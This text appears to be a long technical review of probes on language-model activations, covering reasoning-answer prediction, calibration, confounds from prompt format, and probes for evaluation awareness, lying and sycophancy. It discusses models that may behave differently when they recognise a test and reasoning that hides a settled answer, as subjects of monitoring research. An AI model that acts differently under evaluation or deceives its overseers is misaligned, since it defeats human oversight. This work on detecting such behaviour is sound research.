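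Attending to earlier tokens also makes the probe's readings harder to interpret. If a token at the end of the question strongly indicates answer B, the probe can keep giving that token most of the weight for the rest of the response. A steady reading therefore doesn't show that the later activations still indicate B.

### Why some reasoning looks performative

On MMLU-Redux, the probe and forced answering were accurate from the start of the reasoning, and the text reader reached similar accuracy only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. The probes, trained only on MMLU-Redux, averaged 68% accuracy for R1 and 51% for GPT-OSS on the harder GPQA-Diamond.

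Boppana and colleagues summarised the difference between the probe and the text reader by comparing how fast each one's accuracy rises over a response. If the probe's accuracy rises from 0.8 to 1.0 and the text reader's from 0.4 to 1.0, the slopes are 0.2 and 0.6, and the difference is 0.4.

| Model and test | Probe against text reader | Forced answer against text reader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
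| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when the model is already confident of its final answer but keeps writing as if still working it out. In one example, R1 had to choose the meaning of the term "New World Order" from four options. The probe gave option B a probability of more than 90% before R1 had written anything. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's reading stayed the same. Boppana and colleagues suggest this happens because training rewards correct final answers but doesn't reward a model for stating its answer as soon as it has one.

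The difference in slopes is an imperfect measure of how much the text hides the model's answer. If a probe stayed 0.3 ahead of the text reader throughout, the difference in slopes would be zero, even though the text was hiding the answer.

A bigger problem is that the text reader was instructed not to solve the question itself and to return "N/A" when in doubt, while the other two methods had no such restriction. On an easy question, a strong model could often predict R1's choice by answering the question, before R1 had written a word. Part of the gap on MMLU-Redux therefore comes from information that the reader had but was told to ignore. Comparing the other methods with a second text reader that is allowed to answer the question would show how much the activations add.

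The readings can still save computation. Stopping R1 once the probe reached 95% confidence saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU-Redux and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, an 80% threshold saved half the tokens and also kept 97% of the accuracy. An operator would have to choose the threshold for each kind of question.

### Changes of mind

Some probe predictions do change during a response. One question was about what a line of code prints in Python 3. The probe on R1 initially predicted B, the correct answer for Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90% as R1 went through the options. At step 38, R1 compared the two versions and corrected itself, and the probe's prediction changed too.

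Boppana and colleagues looked for a general pattern by having Gemini mark turning points, the steps where a model backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation. In 215 of 522 R1 responses on MMLU-Redux, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout. These responses had 0.020 turning points per step, compared with 0.045 in the others. For GPT-OSS, the figures were 0.053 and 0.096 respectively.

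This suggests that expressions of doubt often reflect real uncertainty. However, the paper's summary says that turning points appear "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's reading, which is too strong for a rate that only doubles.

The probe is better at identifying responses in which the model is unsure than at identifying when it reconsiders. With R1 on MMLU-Redux, reconsiderations were about twice as common in the ten steps after the probe's reading jumped by 20 percentage points. But the pattern didn't hold on GPQA-Diamond, and the results for GPT-OSS depended on the size of the window and the jump.

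### Which steps matter

A model can settle on an answer gradually, with some steps contributing much more than others. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) studied five models with 1.5 to 20 billion parameters as they solved mathematics problems. They treated each sentence as a step and looked for a small set of steps that still leads to the right answer.

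The core has to pass two tests. Sufficiency is the share of five sampled completions that are correct when the model sees only the core steps and must then answer. Attainability measures how natural the shortened reasoning is for the model:

attainability = 1 − (PPL(core) − PPL(full)) / (PPL(answer alone) − PPL(full))

PPL is perplexity, which is high when the model gives a text a low probability. If perplexity is 2 for the full reasoning, 12 for the bare answer and 4 for the core, attainability is 0.8. Both measures must reach 0.8. Without the second test, a single sentence stating the answer would qualify as a core.

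Trying every combination of steps is impossible, so the method uses gradients to estimate how much each step influences later ones. It first discards steps with little influence on the answer and labels them "removable". It then tries to remove the remaining steps one by one and labels those it keeps "important". Steps removed in this second stage get no label, so the probes only had to separate fairly clear cases.

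The core contained 18–31% of the steps up to the point where the model could first answer reliably. When Gemini 2.5 Pro chose and ranked the steps from the text, the cores were larger, at 31–43%. Removing steps in random order gave cores of 22–33%, so Gemini's selection did worse than random removal.

The probe is a small neural network that receives a step's activations from all layers, averaged over the step's tokens. It classified 80–84% of steps correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Because attention is causal, the later steps that use the current one cannot affect these activations. Gemini reached at most 60%, even though it was given the complete reasoning.

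Nikankin and colleagues ran an unusually thorough set of controls:

- Probes trained on random labels scored 50%.
- Labels from the random-order removal, which uses no gradients, gave 75–83%. The probes were therefore not just recovering the gradient scores behind the original labels.
- Accuracy fell to 57–76% when the model processed each step without the problem and the earlier steps.
- A model with random weights gave lower accuracy, though still above chance.
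- A regression on position, length, numbers, repetition and typical phrases also beat chance, but did much worse than the probe.

In another control, probes on a different model's activations predicted the labels about as well as probes on the activations of the model that wrote the solution. The signal is evidently available to any capable model that reads the reasoning, as with the hallucination probes tested on other models' text. The comparison with Gemini doesn't show that the text lacks the information, because the probes were trained on many labelled examples and Gemini had none. ModernBERT, a small text model trained on the labels, still did worse than the probes, but a large model trained the same way would be a better test.

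"Important" here means only that a step belongs to one small set of steps that is enough to reach the answer, and other sets might have worked as well. Removing a single step from the full reasoning rarely changed the answer, because other steps could make up for it.

### Forecasts and stated probabilities

A probe can also follow a model's confidence. Sarfati and colleagues studied a model with 8 billion parameters trained to forecast news events. The model reads a question, usually with five news articles, then reasons and gives an answer and the probability that the answer is correct. Their probes estimated this probability from the model's activations at every layer and at seven points in the reasoning.

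They compared mean, attention and covariance pooling. To keep the number of pairs manageable, their covariance probe first reduces each activation in two ways:

C = (XL)ᵀ(XR) / N

X has one row for each of the N tokens, and L and R are learned matrices that each reduce an activation to 64 numbers. Each entry of C is the product of one number from L and one from R, averaged over the N tokens, so the linear readout receives 64 × 64 = 4,096 values. With two tokens, if both numbers are 1 at the first token and −1 at the second, their average product is 1. If the second number has the opposite sign at both tokens, the average product is −1. Each number averages 0 in both cases.

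On the forecasting model, attention probes ranked answers well but were overconfident. Covariance probes ranked them about as well and gave more accurate probabilities. This advantage didn't hold across models, since Sarfati and colleagues chose a mean-pooled probe for GLM-4.7-Flash and an attention probe for GLM-4.5-Air.

The main measure was expected calibration error. It groups predictions by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and the share correct in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. The covariance probe's error was 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated probabilities. When the model's stated probability was about 0.93, it was right 70% of the time, and when the stated probability was about 0.75, it was right only 44% of the time.

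The probe separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as the stated probabilities did, with an AUROC of 0.756 against 0.758. Its only advantage was therefore in the scale of its probabilities, and a simple correction learned from past forecasts could probably provide much of that. The probe had learned from answers marked right or wrong, but the stated probabilities had not been corrected using such answers. In a separate mathematics test, Sarfati and colleagues corrected the stated probabilities of a model trained to state its confidence. These had a slightly lower calibration error than the probe, 0.125 against 0.143, but the probe ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.929 against 0.865 for the best alternative.

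Probes also responded to evidence that the written reasoning didn't reflect. Sarfati and colleagues removed one article at a time and found 460 cases in which the stated probability moved by more than 0.05. In 107 of them (23%), the wording of the reasoning changed no more than it did between repeated runs on the same prompt. The probe's output moved in the same direction as the stated probability in 78.5% of these cases.

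Sarfati and colleagues call the probe a lie detector because shifts in its estimates correlated with shifts in the model's stated probability at 0.57, compared with only 0.22 for changes in the reasoning text. But this comparison favors the probe, because the probe estimates the same quantity that the model states, while the text measure only compares wording. A fairer baseline would be a language model that estimates the probability from the written reasoning.

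### Has the model already decided?

An accurate early reading may mean that the model's answer is already fixed and the remaining reasoning does not affect it, but there are at least three other explanations.

The probe may be predicting the answer from the question alone. In Boppana and colleagues' experiments, probes beat chance while the model was still reading the question. A probe this simple can't know the answers to thousands of questions, so it presumably relies on the model's knowledge. But the activations could mark B as the most plausible option without the model having chosen it. The random-label control, on which the probe scored 28%, doesn't distinguish between these possibilities. Random labels have no relation to the question or to any decision, so a probe trained on them would fail on new questions whether the original probe detects plausibility or a choice.

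In the forecasting study, probes at the end of the prompt already had an AUROC of about 0.76. They may partly have detected whether the articles contained the answer, since the model was right 86–94% of the time when the answer was in the articles and 26–33% of the time when it wasn't.

The model may instead have only an early leaning. The Python example shows that even a reading of 90% can be overturned. Forced answering has the same limitation, because it shows only what the model would answer if it had to stop at that point. On 67% of questions, a larger forecasting model, with 32 billion parameters, gave the same answer when forced to skip its reasoning as it usually gave after reasoning. Some of the differences on the remaining third are probably due to chance, since reasoned answers also vary between runs. Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points, but it can change an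 answer without making it correct.

Finally, the model may already have written the answer down. GLM-4.7-Flash often drafted its answer while reasoning, and when Sarfati and colleagues excluded such drafts, only 423 of 2,960 test responses were usable. On these, the probe's AUROC exceeded that of the stated probability by 0.055 (95% interval −0.006 to 0.111), compared with 0.099 on the full set. For GLM-4.5-Air, the probe still led by 0.110 after they removed responses that had stated a probability early.

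The three studies guarded against these explanations to different degrees.

| Control | Boppana and colleagues | Nikankin and colleagues | Sarfati and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random or shuffled labels | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Questions answerable without reasoning | Kept, with forced answers for comparison | Removed | Kept, with forced answers for comparison |
| Answer already in the text | Compared with a text reader | Removed steps that state it | Separate test without drafted answers |
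| Surface features | None reported | Position, length and wording | Length of reasoning |
| Model with random weights | No | Yes | No |

A more direct test would change the reasoning that follows an early probe reading. Suppose the probe assigns answer B a probability of 90% at step 5. A researcher could replace the next few steps with a plausible argument for C and let the model continue. If the model usually still answers B, the early reading reflected something close to a decision. If it switches to C, the answer still depended on later reasoning.

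## Spurious signals from prompt structure

A probe can score well without detecting the intended property. This happens when layout, wording or speaker markers correlate with the label in the training data, and the probe learns to recognise those features instead. It still does well on held-out texts from the same source, because the correlation holds there too, and fails only on texts where the correlation is absent.

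Suppose 90% of the harmful texts in a dataset contain a bulleted list, and 10% of the harmless ones do. A probe that detects only lists has an AUROC of 0.90 on held-out texts from this dataset. On a dataset where lists are equally common in both classes, its AUROC is 0.50.

*Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) uses a simple example to show that a score can have a perfect AUROC and still depend on a confound. Let T be 1 if the property is present and 0 if absent, and define N the same way for a confound. The scores T and T + 0.5N both rank every positive text above every negative one, because positives get at least 1 and negatives at most 0.5. But adding the confound to a text raises only the second score.

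Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, tested how well a probe can perform using confounds alone, with an image model and 148 kinds of object. For an object such as a horse, they trained an ordinary probe and collected images that it wrongly flagged as containing horses. They then trained a new probe to separate these false alarms from other images without horses. Although their training data contained no examples of the object, the new probes detected it with 74% accuracy on average, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. Some false alarms may have shown animals that resemble horses, so accidental features such as backgrounds probably don't explain the whole result.

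### How structure reaches the probe

Bajwa and Poesio removed template tokens because they diluted the average, but these tokens can also reveal a text's length. If every message comes with 30 template tokens, they make up half of a 60-token input and a tenth of a 300-token one. The average activation therefore depends on length, and a mean-pooled probe can use this to distinguish the classes if one has longer messages. Conversations with more turns also contain more end-of-turn markers.

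Leaving the system prompt out of the detection mask doesn't remove its influence, because attention can carry information from the system prompt to the tokens in the mask. For their deception probes, Bajwa and Poesio used pairs of prompts in which one system prompt described the assistant as honest and the other as deceptive. The assistant then began the same true statement in both, for example "The planet Pluto was reclassified as". The mask covered only the statement, 7 of the 56 tokens in this example. A classifier given only those words could do no better than chance, but three of the five probes reached an AUROC of 1.000 on held-out pairs.

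That information could be an intention to deceive or just a trace of the word "deceptive". Bajwa and Poesio also tested the probes on 54 examples in which the same answer was honest or deceptive depending on a scenario in the system prompt. Four of the five probes scored above 0.95, so they probably detect more than one word. In another test, where the system prompt stayed the same and only the answers differed, the best probe scored 0.706. The probes seem better at recognising a system prompt that leads to deception than at recognising a deceptive answer. Model size may also matter, since the model here had 8 billion parameters and an earlier probe on a model with 70 billion scored 0.964 on the same examples.

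Sometimes the two classes have entirely different formats. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, examined a set of 400 prompts that several studies use to test whether models can tell a test from ordinary use. The test prompts are synthetic multiple-choice questions, and the others are real user requests. A classifier that only counted words separated them with an AUROC of 0.993, using words such as "choice" for the test prompts and "write" and "message" for the user requests. Almost any probe that responds to format would do well on this set.

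### User requests rewritten as test questions

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the results are misleading. Researchers usually train probes for this ability on benchmark questions and user requests, so format and context vary together. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) separates the two by using all four combinations of format and context.

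The benchmark questions came from three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, and the user requests came from ShareGPT, a collection of real conversations. Devbunova used the opening lines of dialogues from MuTual, a test of dialogue reasoning, as evaluation prompts in a conversational format. DeepSeek-V3 rewrote user requests as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems to provide examples of ordinary use in a test format.

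Devbunova then trained logistic regression probes on the last token of each prompt in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The standard probe learned from benchmark questions and unedited user requests. The paired probe learned from all four sets, so format no longer predicted the label. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe classified as evaluation at layer 24.

| Prompts | Context | Format | Standard probe | Paired probe |
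|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Evaluation | Test | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening lines from MuTual | Evaluation | Conversation | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User requests | Ordinary use | Conversation | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Rewritten user requests | Ordinary use | Test | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe's results followed format in all four sets. Length is unlikely to be the reason, because Devbunova matched the lengths of the benchmark questions and user requests used in training. Tone didn't explain the result either, since the probe classified almost none of the user requests as evaluation when DeepSeek-V3 made them formal but left them free-form. DeepSeek-V3 had initially filled in answers to some of the rewritten questions, and removing these answers raised the share classified as evaluation from 55–70% to 94–95%.

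Some of the 94.5% may not be mistakes. A request turned into a question with four lettered options no longer looks like something a user would send, so a model could reasonably take it for a test. Even so, the standard probe's high accuracy on the usual data is not evidence that it detects anything beyond format.

The paired probe's success is less convincing, because its training and test prompts came from the same four sources, split 80/20. It may have learned to recognise MuTual's style and DeepSeek-V3's way of rewriting requests. Its perfect score on the MuTual lines strengthens this suspicion, since ordinary dialogue contains little that could reveal a test.

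Devbunova also applied both probes to 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, which contain harmful requests for testing models' safeguards. Both probes classified every prompt as ordinary use. These prompts may look like real requests to the model, but the result provides no evidence that the paired probe recognises evaluations from new sources. A better test would train the probe on some datasets, test it on others, and use a different model for the rewriting.

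### One concept in 36 framings

Noël kept the task text identical and varied only the instructions around it. Six framings presented the task as part of an evaluation, such as a trial monitored by an oversight team, and six presented it as ordinary use, such as a private chat or a job for a waiting user. Noël paired each evaluation framing with each ordinary one and, for each of the 36 pairs, computed a difference-of-means direction from activations averaged over the prompt.

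Because the task text is the same on both sides, its effect largely cancels in the subtraction. The remaining difference reflects everything that distinguishes the two framings, including mentions of supervisors, agents or private chats. Two directions from the same pair of framings, computed on different halves of the task texts, had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions from different pairs averaged only 0.37. The result was similar when Noël used the last token instead of the average.

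The choice of framings also affected comparisons between models. Noël scored each direction on the 400 prompts described above. The score was the largest distance of the AUROC from 0.5 at any layer, so a score of 0.17 means an AUROC of 0.67 or 0.33. In three examples, Noël contrasted the monitored trial with different descriptions of ordinary use and correlated the scores of four Qwen2.5 models with the logarithm of their size.

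| Ordinary-use framing | Score at 0.5 billion parameters | Score at 7 billion | Correlation with size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent partway through a task | 0.170 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| Requests from an application | 0.158 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| Private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher who tried only one of these framings could conclude that larger models are more aware of being tested, less aware, or neither. Across the 36 pairs, 21 correlations were positive and 15 were negative. A correlation based on four models is normally weak evidence, but the trends for the 36 pairs were similar on separate halves of the test prompts (correlation 0.78). Positive and negative correlations both appeared in two other model families as well.

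Differences between the models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in scores. Much of the remainder came from models responding differently to different framings. Noël uses a standard formula for the reliability of a comparison between models:

reliability = V_m / (V_m + V_f/k + V_i/n + V_r/(kn))

Here V_m is the variance between models, V_f is the variance from models reacting differently to framings, V_i is the corresponding variance for sets of test prompts, and V_r is the remaining variance. The comparison uses k framing pairs and n sets of test prompts. With one of each, the reliability is 0.018 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding sets of test prompts without limit raises it only to 0.021, because V_f is 13.4 times as large as V_i and only more framing pairs reduce the effect of V_f. Adding framing pairs without limit raises the reliability to 0.541.

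The 0.8% should not be taken as a general constant. If the four models are about equally aware of being tested, even a perfect instrument would measure little variance between them. Single-framing reliability also varied in the other two families but stayed at or below 0.263, well below the conventional standard of 0.80.

Another check used training pairs and results from an earlier study by Manek. Noël randomly swapped which member of each pair counted as evaluation, so that the resulting direction contained no information about evaluation. Its average score was still 70–116% of the published score. The two classes of test prompts differ so much that many directions partly separate them, and choosing the best layer raises the score further. When Noël corrected for the choice of the best layer in a study by Chaudhary and colleagues, the correlation between score and model size fell only from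 0.600 to 0.561. The data needed to run the random-swap test on that study were not available.

A prompt can change what the model computes, so a direction that changes with the prompt is not always spurious. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) compares plain statements with the same statements placed between "Is the following correct?" and "Answer:". For simple facts, the probe directions in the two cases were nearly perpendicular in some layers. The two cases also ended in different tokens, but replacing the final colon with a full stop gave consistent results in the layers where truth was detectable. Different wordings of the instruction produced similar directions.

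Adding an instruction also helped some probes transfer. Probes trained on arithmetic with two operations reached a mean AUROC of 0.96 on simple facts when the prompt included an instruction to make a judgement, but transferred only weakly without that instruction. The instruction may have made the model represent correctness more uniformly. A probe should therefore be tested with the same kinds of prompts it will be used on.

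Poulis and colleagues also found a confound in the early layers. Probes trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" were almost perfect from layer 4 of Llama-3.1-8B. On negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", probes at layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, meaning they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. The probes may have detected whether the city and country belong together, which matches truth only when the statement is not negated.

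### True and false answers under the same persona

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested whether probes for lies and deception still work when a model plays a character with false beliefs. They created 15 personas, including a conspiracy theorist and a medieval physician, and asked each about 100 yes-or-no questions on which its beliefs conflict with the facts. Three models answered every question both as the persona and as a helpful assistant, which gave 8,916 responses. The study counts an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as an assistant.

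In this form, the system prompt reveals the label, because every true answer follows the assistant prompt and every false one follows a persona prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues also placed both answers after the persona prompt, so that the system prompt gives no clue to which is true. With a conspiracy theorist persona, for example, one answer says that the moon landing was real and the other says that the government filmed it on a set.

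They also built three tests in which the true answer conflicts with a possible confound:

- **Likelihood.** Example questions with wrong answers, along with a rule that rewards such answers, make the false answer more probable than the true one.
- **Persona belief.** The system prompt gives the persona a private false belief, such as that 7 × 6 is 13, without telling it to state that belief.
- **Compliance.** The user asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", breaks the formatting instruction, while the wrong answer, "[11]", follows it.

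The table shows results on Llama-3.3-70B for eight earlier probes and two from von Klinski and colleagues, one adapted to chat from one of the eight and the other new. A high AUROC here means the probe ranks true answers above false ones.

| Training data | Original prompts | Same persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, no chat format | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
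| The same statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Role-play with a motive to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Honest and dishonest replies in the same context | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
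| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Several probes that scored well on the original prompts scored badly once the system prompt was the same for both answers. The score of the probe that reads the model's reply to "Did you lie?" fell from 0.901 to 0.328, so it usually ranked the persona's false answer as more honest. The score of the probe trained on honest and dishonest replies in the same context hardly changed, presumably because the system prompt hadn't revealed the label in its training data either.

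All but one of the earlier probes scored below chance on the compliance test, so those probes mostly follow compliance when it conflicts with truth. They may still carry some information about truth. For example, the score T + 2N, where T stands for truth and N for compliance, would rank answers by N whenever the two conflict, even though T contributes to it.

A high score on the compliance test does not show that a probe detects truth, because a probe that responded only to broken instructions would also do well. The probe based on "Are you being deceptive?" reached 0.956 on compliance, but it ranked true answers below false ones on the original prompts and on the persona-belief test.

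The new probe's training data included simple affirmative and negated statements about cities, translations and chemical symbols, as well as questions that the system prompt instructed the model to answer incorrectly. In those questions, the true answer was unlikely and broke the instruction, so the probe could not reliably use likelihood or compliance as a substitute for truth. The probe reads the end-of-turn marker, a template token that is the same in every example but can carry information from the whole answer.

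The probe's perfect scores on the confound tests are partly by design, because its training data removed two of the three confounds. Its score of 0.976 under the persona prompt is better evidence, since the training data contained no such personas. True answers in this test have an assistant's neutral tone and false ones have a persona's tone, but the probe was trained on plain statements, so it had little opportunity to learn that difference.

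Other confounds probably remain. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three confound tests but scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the persona prompt. Something other than the three tested confounds must have caused that failure.

### Attention probes and token displays

These three studies don't show whether learned attention makes the problem better or worse. Devbunova used last-token probes, Noël averaged over the prompt and used the last token as a check, and von Klinski and colleagues tested linear probes with the original papers' token choices. There are fewer direct tests of attention probes.

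In principle, a learned query could make a format shortcut much stronger. Suppose every test question in the training data contains the marker "Answer:" and no user request does. If the marker is one token in a prompt of 100, a mean-pooled probe gives it 1% of the weight. An attention probe gives it 80% if the query product is 6 higher for the marker than for the other tokens. During training, each test question also pushes the query in a similar direction because the marker is always the same, while informative words vary from prompt to prompt.

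Such a probe may fail badly on a test question without the marker, because the weights then spread over the remaining tokens, whose values had little influence on the score in training.

Displaying the attention weights could expose this mistake, because "Answer:" would stand out in many prompts. A last-token probe provides no comparable check. But the display would be less useful when the label is in the system prompt. In Bajwa and Poesio's deception data, any highlighted word would come from an innocuous statement about Pluto, and the display would not show that the signal came from the system prompt.

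Even when a probe attends to a plausible word, it may be relying on a spurious signal. Bajwa and Poesio trained an attention probe to detect sycophancy, here meaning agreement with a user's false claim. In one reply, the probe put 0.38 of its weight on the word that repeated the user's wrong answer. Sycophantic and candid replies differ at this word, but the probe might be detecting repetition instead of sycophancy. Replies that rightly agreed with the user made up 29% of the negative examples in the training data. Bajwa and Poesio did not measure how well the probe separates these replies from sycophantic ones, and they list this as a limitation.

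Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, looked for effects of format cues on a model's own judgement instead of a probe's. They asked two Phi-3 models whether prompts were evaluations and used integrated gradients, a method that divides a model's output among the input tokens. The top 5% of tokens accounted for about 70% of the attribution in the smaller model and about 45% in the larger one. Multiple-choice markers were prominent among the smaller model's top tokens. The prompts were written to contain format cues and artificial details, so the results don't show how often such cues matter in ordinary text. They do suggest that a probe might depend on format because the model's own judgement does.

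*Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) divided a probe's score among tokens in a similar way and checked whether the important tokens were words typical of the predicted relation. The rank correlation was only about 0.1, which suggests the probe wasn't simply matching words. However, nearly half of the positive evidence fell on words that supported the prediction, so the low correlation doesn't rule out some reliance on them.

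McKenzie and colleagues checked whether their high-stakes attention probe relied only on individual words. They trained a classifier on word frequencies from the same synthetic messages, giving more weight to words that are rare across texts. This classifier did significantly worse than the attention probe on the evaluation datasets. The probe had therefore learned more than a list of words that indicate high stakes, but it could still be using a broader cue, such as an urgent tone.

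### What each control rules out

| Control | What it rules out | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Detection mask | Direct reading of the excluded tokens | Information that attention carried from them to later tokens |
| Matched pairs | Differences in whatever the two texts share, such as topic | Everything else that changes along with the property |
| Crossed design | The feature that the design varies independently of the label | Other features, including the style of particular datasets |
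| Text-only baseline | Simple text cues as a full explanation, if the probe does clearly better | Cues that the baseline cannot detect |
| Random labels | Memorisation by a flexible probe | Confounds that go along with the real labels |
| Nuisance edits | Strong reliance on a named confound | Confounds that nobody named |

The test data have to be matched as well as the training data. The probe in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* was built from 16 matched pairs of prompts, but its test data include real conversations from WildChat and school mathematics problems from GSM8K. These differ in format, so the probe could still be separating them by format. Noël's framings were also closely matched, since they surrounded identical text, but the directions still depended on the wording.

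**Text-only baselines.** Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes reporting how much of the possible improvement over a text-only baseline a probe achieves:

share = (probe − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline)

The ceiling is the best score that the full input allows, which Garg sets to 1 for most published probes. Garg's baselines use short sequences of words or characters. For the truth probes of Marks and Tegmark, one baseline trained on statements comparing numbers classified statements about Spanish translations with 49% accuracy. The probes reached 97%, so they closed (0.97 − 0.49)/(1 − 0.49), or 0.94, of the gap between the baseline and the ceiling. Within the number datasets, however, the baseline reached 97–99%, so a high probe score there is little evidence that the probe detects more than word or character patterns.

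On conversations from which earlier probes had inferred a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, the baseline also reached 92–98% accuracy, compared with 94–98% for the probes. Garg notes that this doesn't prove the model lacks a representation of the user. The conversations were written to reveal these attributes, so the text and the activations would both contain them.

A stricter test uses texts with misleading cues. *Structured but Silent* (2026) trained probes to predict which capabilities a query requires, then tested them on 220 queries whose wording suggested the wrong answer. The probes got all three parts of the prediction right for 60% of queries, compared with 36–39% for three text-based classifiers. This is better evidence than a comparison on ordinary queries, where the wording usually suggests the right answer.

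**Random labels.** Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked whether a probe finds information in the activations or learns the task by itself. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to identify parts of speech such as nouns and verbs. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising the label for each word. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

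| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger network gained 0.1 percentage points on the real task but was far better at memorising, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task doesn't resemble language. The control task gives "love" the same label in every sentence, although the word can be a noun or a verb.

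Random-label controls cannot rule out spurious signals from prompt format, because randomizing the labels breaks the link between format and label. A probe that detects only multiple-choice layout would do well on the real labels and badly on random ones, so it would look highly selective. Testing for a suspected confound requires a control that preserves its link to the labels.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) controls for token position. Its probes predict whether a hidden state from a model's reasoning leads to success. Because success rates differ by position, a probe could score well by recognising position alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels only among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate. All 50 real probes at the main layers had a higher AUROC than their controls, by an average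 of 0.28 on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.26 on Qwen2.5-7B.

The same method could test whether a probe relies on format by shuffling labels within each format. If every multiple-choice question has the label 1 and every user request has the label 0, shuffling within formats changes no labels. The control probe then scores as well as the real one, which shows that format and evaluation can't be distinguished with this data.

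**Nuisance edits.** Klein measures reliance on a confound by changing only the confound in a text and seeing how far the probe's score moves:

sensitivity = average change in score / average difference between the classes

In one experiment, probes rated the service in restaurant reviews. The confound was the reviewer's opinion of the food, which agreed with their opinion of the service in 90% of the training data. Among probes on Qwen2.5-7B with an AUROC statistically equivalent to the best, rewriting only what a review said about the food moved the service score more than halfway to the other class (a sensitivity of 0.54 to 0.83). Among equally accurate probes that distinguished surgeons from nurses, changing the person's gender gave a sensitivity of 0.09 to 0.42. Edits that changed neither the target nor the confound had little effect.

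The training data caused most of this reliance. In ordinary product reviews, words such as "I" and "my" are almost unrelated to sentiment. When Klein selected training reviews in which these words correlated with sentiment, the probes depended on them at least as much as on negation, which naturally correlates with negative reviews. When the target and confound were uncorrelated in the training data, most of the systematic effect disappeared.

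Designers can reduce the problem without writing edited texts if they have labels for the confound. Klein chose probes by their AUROC on development examples where the target and confound labels disagreed. For surgeons and nurses on Qwen2.5-7B, this lowered the sensitivity from 0.22 to 0.13 and reduced ordinary AUROC by only 0.001. The sensitivity fell to 0.03 when the candidates also included probes trained after removing gender-related directions from the activations.

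These experiments used linear probes on averaged activations, but the same edits would work for an attention probe. A designer could remove "Answer:" from a test question, add it to a user request and measure how much each score changes. To find confounds that nobody thought to edit, the designer would also need test data from sources not used in training.

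## What a highlighted token shows

A heat map colours each token by its probe score or attention weight. The conclusion that the darkest token determined the model's output combines three claims that need different evidence.

| Claim | How to test it |
|---|---|
| The probe gave the token a high score or weight | Read the number off the probe |
| The probe's output depends on the token | Leave its vector out of the pool, or edit the word and run the model again |
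| The model uses what the activation encodes | Change the activation and see whether the model's output changes |

### Weight, effect and origin

In an attention probe, token *k* has a weight a_k and a score s_k, and the text's score f is the weighted average. Dropping token *k* and rescaling the other weights so that they add up to 1 lowers the text's score by

a_k (s_k − f) / (1 − a_k)

A token therefore has no effect if its score equals the text's score, however large its weight. Suppose three tokens have weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 and scores of 1, 3 and −1, so the text's score is 1. The first token would be the darkest in a display of the weights, but dropping it leaves the text's score at 1. Dropping the second lowers the score to 0.5, and dropping the third raises it to 1.5.

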